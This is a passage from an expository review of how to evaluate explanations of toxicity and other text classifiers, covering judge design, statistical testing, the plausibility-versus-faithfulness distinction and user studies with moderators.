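Both figures are for the explanations with easier features. Rossberg and colleagues consider direct choice the more sensitive test. One reason may be that people use rating scales very differently, whereas a direct comparison is not affected by whether someone tends to give high or low ratings. Differences between participants accounted for 55% of the remaining variance in ratings for telephone customers and 80% for smokers.

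However, sensitivity alone can't explain the difference, because the explanations with almost no advantage in ratings had the larger advantage in choices. The two groups also answered different questions. The scale covered several aspects of quality, while the choice was only about understanding, and people may well find "height" easier to understand than "serum creatinine" without thinking the explanation better overall. Choices also don't measure how much better an explanation is, and nearly everyone might prefer one that is only slightly clearer.

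Ranking is more reliable than rating for some qualities but not for others. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) compared the two methods on summaries. For coherence, judges agreed more when they ranked summaries (0.43) than when they rated them (0.22). For repetition, they agreed more when they rated them (0.27 against 0.18). Most summaries contained little repetition and judges could not declare ties, so much of the ranking was probably arbitrary. The same problem can arise with toxic comments that contain one obvious insult, because the explanations for both classifiers will often highlight it. Asking judges to choose between two explanations, with ties allowed, seems the best basic format for comparing two classifiers. A short rating of each explanation can also show whether the preferred one is good.

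### Who judges, and how many

Who should judge the explanations depends on who will use them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recruited crowd workers for the product reviews and mostly graduate students in relevant subjects for the abstracts. Only the judges of the abstracts could sometimes identify the better network. But the texts and the way the worse network was trained also differed, so expertise may not explain the result.

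Experts are hard to recruit in large numbers. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites a review of 73 sources in which most studies had only five to ten experts. Professional moderators are the obvious experts on toxicity, but members of the groups that toxic posts attack may notice things that moderators miss.

Control questions help to remove careless judges. Schuff and colleagues, for example, replaced a worker who failed all three of their trap sentences. Control questions should check whether people are reading, such as by asking them to select a particular answer. A question that asks which of two plausible highlights is better instead removes people who disagree with the researchers.

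Many studies have too few judgements. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calculates that a common design, in which three workers rate each of 100 items, will often miss a difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), which had people judge groups of related words, did this kind of calculation in advance and found that it needed at least fifteen judges per item.

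The total number of judges matters separately from the number of judgements. Three judgements on each of 100 texts could come from three people or from 300, and Steen and Markert found that only 26 of 95 evaluations of summaries described this fully. The usual statistical tests treat every judgement as independent, but one person's judgements all reflect that person's taste. In simulations with no real difference between systems, these tests found a significant difference about 40% of the time when the same three people judged everything, and about 8% of the time with 60 judges. The rate should have been 5%.

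A mixed-effects model allows for these differences. For judge *j* and post *i*, let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability of choosing the first classifier's explanation, leaving ties aside:

log[*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)] = β + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ

Here β is the overall preference, *u*ⱼ is the judge's personal leaning and *v*ᵢ is the effect of the post. Rossberg and colleagues fitted a model of this kind. For the telephone customers, β was 0.60, which corresponds to the 64.5% in the table, and the standard deviation of *u*ⱼ was 1.08. A judge one standard deviation below average would therefore choose the favoured explanation 38% of the time, compared with 84% for a judge one standard deviation above average.

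On the probability scale, judges in that study varied by roughly 20 percentage points. If τ is this variation, *J* the number of judges and *N* the number of judgements, the standard error of the overall share is approximately

√(τ²/*J* + 0.25/*N*)

With 600 judgements, the standard error is about 14 points if they come from two people and about 4 points if they come from 30. Collecting more judgements from the same two people would hardly reduce the 14-point error.

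Researchers can also calculate each person's preference first and then compare people. *GnnXemplar* (2025) compared explanations in words with explanations as diagrams and found that 45 of 60 participants chose words more often and 15 chose diagrams, which is clear evidence of a general preference. By contrast, *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025) pools the choices of 14 people, who chose explanations written by people 447 times and ChatGPT's 365 times, and analyses them as 812 independent choices (*p* = 0.004). Preferences varied widely between participants, so the *p*-value overstates how confident we can be that other people would show the same preference.

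Steen and Markert found that when a study compares systems using a fixed number of judgements, it is better to have each text judged once, with the texts divided among as many judges as practical, than to collect several judgements per text. Deciding which explanation is better for one particular post takes several judges.

### Testing the published results

RA-CNN beat AT-CNN on 72 reviews and lost on 34, with 60 ties. A sign test asks how likely such a lopsided result would be if each decided review were a coin toss:

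*p* = 2 × [C(106, 72) + C(106, 73) + … + C(106, 106)] / 2¹⁰⁶ ≈ 0.0003

C(106, 72) is the number of ways to choose 72 reviews out of 106, and the factor of 2 allows for an equally large lead in the other direction. Chance is a poor explanation of RA-CNN's lead. The 95% confidence interval for its share of decided reviews runs from about 59% to 76%. Splitting the ties evenly gives 102 to 64, and *p* is still only about 0.004.

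The test assumes that the majority decisions on different reviews are independent. Some workers probably judged many reviews, so the true uncertainty is larger. Correcting for this would require the number of workers and their individual answers, which Strout and colleagues don't give. The test also covers only one trained copy of each network.

In ToxCCIn, the more serious uncertainty comes from the 22% of cases that the researchers dropped because the annotators disagreed. If the 78% agreement rate refers to the choice of explanation and still holds after removing the 22 posts that both annotators considered non-toxic, BERT-MT's share of all posts is 0.78 × 53.7%, or 41.9%. The table shows how the result changes under different treatments of the disagreements.

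| Treatment of disagreements | BERT-MT | Logistic regression | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 53.7% | 24.0% | 22.3% |
| All go to BERT-MT | 63.9% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| All go to logistic regression | 41.9% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| Both answers count, worst case for BERT-MT | 41.9% | 29.7% | 28.4% |

If a third judge had chosen logistic regression on every disputed post, which is very unlikely, BERT-MT's lead would have shrunk from 30 points to about one. When two annotators disagree, at most one of them can have chosen logistic regression, so counting each annotator's answer separately gives BERT-MT a lead of at least 12 points. Including the disputed posts would therefore change the size of BERT-MT's lead but not the overall ranking.

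The result for OLID is less certain. The combined percentages match those for the two datasets only if about 68% of the counted posts were Civil Comments, compared with 63% of the posts selected. The study must therefore have dropped a larger share of the tweets than of the comments, probably about a third compared with less than a fifth. If all the disagreements on OLID were counted in favor of logistic regression, it would win on that dataset.

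Xiang and colleagues also appear to have used only two annotators. If people judging toxicity explanations differ as much as those in the study of telephone customers, BERT-MT's 69% share has a standard error of about 14 points, which puts it less than one and a half standard errors above 50%. The two annotators clearly preferred BERT-MT's explanations on these posts, but this is weak evidence about what other readers would prefer.

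### A model protocol

A study could test whether learning from marked spans improves a toxicity classifier's explanations as follows:

1. Train BERT-MT and a version with the same architecture that learns only from post labels, three times each. Report the accuracy of every run, and do not select runs by their explanations.
2. Choose 400 toxic and 200 harmless posts that both classifiers flag, and report the two groups separately. Explain half of each group with the classifiers' own word scores and half with LIME.
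3. Show the whole post twice, with whole words highlighted in one colour. Highlight one word for half of the judges and three for the other half. Randomise the order of the posts and which classifier appears on the left.
4. State that both classifiers labelled the post toxic, and ask which highlight better supports that label. Offer four answers: left, right, both equally good, and neither good.
5. Recruit 60 judges, including moderators if the tool is for them, and give each judge ten different posts. Add a few posts that everyone judges, to measure agreement, and one or two questions that check attention.
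6. Count every valid judgement, including disagreements. Analyse the choices with a mixed-effects model, and report both kinds of tie.

If judges vary by 20 points, the standard error would be about 4 points for each explanation method, or slightly more once ties are excluded. Researchers should settle these details before collecting answers. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that researchers can fill in most of *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a standard form for describing such experiments, in advance. The form has a place for a screenshot or description of what judges see, which would let readers check how the highlights looked.

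## What a preferred explanation does not show

Suppose that under this protocol, all 60 judges chose BERT-MT's highlights every time. This would show that readers find these highlights more convincing support for the label "toxic". But the judges see only a post, a label and some coloured words, so their choices would not show whether BERT-MT relied on the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people's judgements of explanations measure plausibility, and that tests of faithfulness should not use them.

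### Why readers cannot check faithfulness

Readers who don't know a classifier's reasons can only compare a highlight with their own understanding of the post. Replacing crowd workers with professional moderators doesn't solve this, because moderators know more about toxic posts but no more about the classifier. Agreement among judges doesn't help either, since they may simply understand the post in the same way.

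Jacovi and Goldberg are especially worried about readers who mistake a convincing explanation for a true one. In their example, a court uses a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the judge believes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning. If the explanation is false, the judge is worse off the more convincing it is.

Measuring what people do with explanations, instead of what they think of them, does not avoid the problem. Highlights can help moderators make better decisions without showing how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong.

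Suppose the classifier labels 100 posts and gets 80 right. A moderator who accepts every label also gets 80 right. The imagined system highlights sensible-looking words in those 80 posts, so the moderator accepts their labels. In the other 20, it highlights commas and full stops, which looks absurd, so the moderator rejects the labels. All 100 decisions are correct, and a user study would report a gain of 20 percentage points. Yet the system picked the words at random, so the highlights don't show the classifier's reasons. A deletion test would reveal this, because removing the highlighted words would change the output no more than removing other random words of the same kind.

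No real system can detect when its classifier is wrong, but explanations will still improve people's decisions if they tend to look better when the classifier is right. A method that produces scattered highlights when the classifier has low confidence could have this effect, whether or not the highlights are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility is a legitimate aim, and they consider it important for some purposes to measure how useful explanations are. Their first guideline is to state which property one is evaluating. In ToxCCIn, the user study supports the claim that annotators found BERT-MT's explanations more reasonable, which is what Xiang and colleagues' definition of interpretability requires. It doesn't support the claim that those explanations describe the model's decisions more accurately.

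The objection to human judgement does not apply to experiments in which people predict a model's output, because a prediction, unlike a preference, can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg list this method, called forward simulation, among the existing ways to check whether an explanation matches the model's decisions.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

The punctuation system can score misleadingly well even on forward simulation if people predict the label of the same text that the explanation is about. A reader who considers a post toxic and sees highlighted commas can infer that the classifier wrongly labelled it harmless. Nguyen's workers predicted labels for the same texts that were explained. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that many explanations also reveal the label in such a test, as LIME's do by including a predicted probability.

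They designed two tests that avoid this. In the forward test, participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predict its output for new texts. Participants then study the same examples again with explanations and repeat the predictions. Any improvement beyond the effect of practice should come from the explanations. In the counterfactual test, participants see a text, its true label and the model's prediction, then predict the model's output for an edited version. They repeat the task with an explanation of the original prediction. The punctuation system would fail this test because participants already know whether the original prediction was right.

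Hase and Bansal also made sure that the model was wrong on half of the texts, so nobody could do well by guessing the true label. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. The models classified film-review excerpts as positive or negative, and people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the researchers tested four kinds of explanation:

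- Anchor gives words that make the prediction very likely wherever they occur.
- The decision-boundary method edits the text step by step until the label changes.
- The prototype method shows a similar example that the model uses for comparison.
- The composite combines the other four.

Before seeing explanations, participants were right about 62.7% of the film reviews. The table shows how much this percentage changed once they saw explanations, and how they rated the explanations when asked "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

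| Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 | 3.85 |
| Composite | +3.8 | −7.3 to +14.9 | 4.47 |

None of these changes is significant, though the intervals are wide enough to include useful gains. Elsewhere in the study, LIME improved predictions about income by 11.3 points, and the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points across both kinds of data. These two improvements are tentative, because the paper reports 20 such comparisons and about one would be significant by chance.

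LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews but came fourth for improvement in accuracy. Individual ratings were no better a guide, since rating a film review explanation 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal note that this doesn't prove there is no relationship. But if there is none, asking people to rate explanations won't show which ones help.

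One of their examples shows why a list of words can be a poor basis for predicting a model's output. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Anchor's explanation of the first prediction was the single word "bittersweet", which gives no information about how the model classifies the sentence without that word. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after participants had seen explanations. Highlighting "brown" in the example BERT-MT got wrong has a similar limitation.

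A written explanation can say what would change the prediction, and recent experiments have tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help others predict them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of people or situations and asked for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

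gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Here *A*₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The models in the study, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had gains of 11% to 37%. Their explanations therefore helped, although 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to steer.

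A gain in prediction does not quite prove that an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain for each family fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. But around nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the original model's workings. Much of the benefit must therefore come from giving sensible reasons for the answer, which helps as long as the model being explained decides much as other models do.

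The predictors in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people, and found that GPT-4's explanations of its answers to general-knowledge questions improved their predictions. When language models made the predictions, explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 31 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one, which already did well without them. The benefit also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. A simulation test for a moderation tool should therefore use moderators as predictors and the kinds of edits that users really make.

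### Choosing the better classifier

Another test is whether people can use explanations to pick the better of two classifiers. Most crowd workers did so in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with religious texts. They succeeded more often when an algorithm selected posts whose explanations covered many of the influential words than when the posts were random, because readers can't notice a flaw that doesn't appear in the examples they see.

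Workers succeeded because the flaw was easy to recognise, as "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. The explanations also had to be faithful enough to include that word, since a method that replaced it with "God" would have made the worse classifier look fine. Ribeiro and colleagues had checked LIME's faithfulness separately, on simple classifiers that used at most ten words of any text. They knew which words these were, and LIME found over 90% of them.

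In a related experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with the decisive parts of each image marked. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. No control group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of this change, though probably not most of it, may come from having a second chance to think.

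Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that the explanations best suited to one purpose can be useless for another. They asked people to choose the more reasonable of two networks, and also ran two other tests. In one, people saw only three highlighted pieces of a text and guessed its class. The score was high if people confidently guessed the class the network had predicted. In the other, people saw evidence for and against a prediction the network was unsure of, and guessed the true class without seeing the text. All scores run from −1 to 1, and each cell gives the result for product reviews, then for scientific abstracts.

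| Explanation | Choosing the better network | Guessing the predicted class | Settling an uncertain case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP (short phrases) | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

LRP, which traces a network's output back to its input, helped people recognise the better network on abstracts. LIME was far better at showing people what the network had predicted, but barely helped them tell a good network from a bad one.

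LIME scored 0.64 on the guessing test even for texts that the network had misclassified, so its highlights led people to the network's wrong answer. This may help an auditor who wants to know why the network made the mistake, but highlights that make a wrong label look right are a danger for a moderator who has to decide whether the label is correct.

### Do explanations help people judge toxic comments?

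Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested for this danger directly. They first had 108 crowd workers rate 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with 54 ratings for each comment. Another 480 people estimated what share of those raters had called each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges: up to 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and over 75%. These participants earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

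Some participants saw a neural network's prediction, some saw highlights on the words it identified as toxic, and some saw both. The researchers chose many comments that the network got wrong, to test whether highlights would help people overrule it, so its predictions were right only 37.5% of the time. In the table, a false negative is an answer in too low a range for the number of raters who called the comment toxic, and a false positive is an answer in too high a range.

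| Help given | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Adding highlights to the prediction changed accuracy by a tenth of a point. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, so a big benefit is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

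Highlights changed which mistakes people made. Compared with no help, highlights alone raised the false negative rate by almost eight percentage points and lowered the false positive rate by almost five. The researchers suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic passages elsewhere. This shift would be harmful for a platform that worries more about missed abuse than about wrongful removals, and it would not be visible from the accuracy figures alone.

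Seeing only the prediction slowed people down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and adding highlights removed the delay. This fits the result for Snapchat's moderators, who worked 7.4% faster with spans that people had tagged. But highlights saved time only compared with showing the prediction alone, and participants who had no help were about as fast as those who saw highlights.

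Another group saw the network's prediction with highlights from a different source, the word weights of a logistic regression classifier. Their accuracy was 51.8%, not significantly different from the 52.4% of the group that saw the network's own highlights. ToxCCIn also compared explanations from a neural network and logistic regression, and its annotators clearly preferred the neural ones. Carton and colleagues used a different network, and about half of their comments had little or no highlighting from either source, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show that a clear preference for one classifier's highlights need not mean people judge comments more accurately with them.

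Written explanations have done better for comments whose toxicity is indirect. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that name the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies. In the study, 454 crowd workers acted as moderators for 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten whose toxicity was easy to miss, and ten harmless ones that looked toxic. Workers chose one of four actions, from allowing the post to blocking it. Two of the researchers wrote one set of explanations, and GPT-3.5 wrote another. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

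| Explanation | Hard toxic posts | Hard harmless posts | Easy posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 56.0 | 85.4 | 61.8 |
| Target group only | 45.9 | 57.7 | 81.5 | 61.7 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 61.8 |
| Written by experts | 51.3 | 63.7 | 84.4 | 66.5 |

Expert explanations improved accuracy by 7.2 points on the hard toxic posts and 7.7 on the hard harmless ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the hard toxic posts, lowered it by about as much on the hard harmless ones, and made no difference overall. All the explanations slowed people down, from a median of 10.6 seconds a post to about 15.

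GPT-3.5 helped less because it correctly explained only 60% of the hard toxic posts. One post it got wrong read "Alabama where eharmony and ancestry are the same website", which implies that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 described it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Of the workers who saw this explanation, 39.8% recognised the post as toxic, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 explained 80% of the hard toxic posts correctly, and current models are much stronger, so the gap between machine and expert explanations is probably smaller now.

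The expert explanations were always right, and they gave the target group as "N/A" when a post was harmless, so workers could almost read the answer from them. This must account for some of the improvement. The explanations also described the posts, not a classifier's decisions about them. An explanation can therefore be useful to moderators even when there is no classifier for it to be faithful to.

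### When people like what doesn't help

In the *BIASX* study, only the experts' explanations improved workers' overall accuracy. Yet workers who saw GPT-3.5's explanations were about as likely to say the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes (77.1%) as those who saw the experts' (78.1%).

People may even prefer the explanations that help them less. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether the fat content of a meal in a photo was above a given percentage. A simulated AI, right three times out of four, gave advice and either listed the main ingredients it had recognised or showed four photos of meals it classed as similar. Of the 65 people who tried both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the lists, and 65% trusted the AI more with them.

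When the AI was right, people did about equally well with photos and lists. When it was wrong, they still answered correctly 63% of the time with photos but only 48% with lists. The researchers suspect that checking a list of ingredients took more effort, so people accepted the AI's advice instead. They repeated the experiment and got the same main results. Comparing photos of food is rather different from reading highlighted comments, but moderators with a long queue also have good reason to avoid extra effort.

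The same study gives reason for caution about forward simulation. Another 183 people saw the two kinds of explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. Their accuracy was 64% with both kinds, and this time 62% preferred the photos. Neither result would have predicted what happened when people made their own decisions. Buçinca and colleagues point out that people must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore it when making a decision.

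A more recent experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), varied how correct an AI's explanations were and compared people's ratings with their ability to predict its decisions. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants said they understood how the AI worked. With explanations that were 55% correct, 37% still said so, and predictions worsened much more than ratings. Answers to the five rating questions correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (0.24 at most). Asking several rating questions may therefore measure people's opinions consistently without showing how much they understood.

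Ratings can also fail to predict how useful an explanation is to another program. For *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of GPT-2 to write explanations for common-sense questions. Three raters judged 28.5% of the first version's explanations to be valid reasoning, against 10.7% of the second's. But a BERT classifier given the explanations did about equally well with both (46.0% and 46.8%), and worse with none (33.8%). The second version's explanations contained more made-up facts, which the raters penalised, but the researchers think some of this material may have given the classifier useful context. This is weaker evidence about moderators, since text that helps a classifier may not help a person.

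Comparing explanations with ones people wrote in advance also cannot replace testing whether they are useful. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, found that similarity to human-written explanations was a poor indicator of how much a language model's explanations helped people. A better indicator was whether an explanation helped in answering similar questions it had not been written for.

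### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Preference still matters after a test shows that an explanation serves its purpose. Moderators may ignore highlights they dislike, and a user who can't understand an accurate explanation gains little from it. Buçinca and colleagues say that preference and trust should complement measures of performance rather than replace them.

An auditor needs faithful explanations and can learn from them even when they look absurd. Someone whose post was removed needs an explanation that is both faithful and clear, so it makes sense to test faithfulness first and then ask people to choose among the explanations that pass. Designers of a moderation tool need to check what happens when the classifier is wrong, because convincing highlights do the most harm then.

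| Purpose | Main measure | Use of preference and overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the model | Deletion tests against random words; whether auditors can predict the labels of edited posts; whether they can find a flaw that researchers planted in a classifier | Low overlap can point to posts worth checking, if other tests support the explanations. Preference is not evidence of faithfulness. |
| Justifying a decision to a user | Deletion tests on the kinds of posts that users appeal about; whether users can predict which edits would change the decision | Preference can identify the clearest of the explanations that pass. High overlap cannot replace the tests. |
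| Speeding up moderators | Time, missed abuse and wrongful removals with and without highlights, for professional moderators, with the classifier's errors reported separately | Overlap can help narrow down the candidates before the experiment. Preference can show which tool moderators would be willing to use. |
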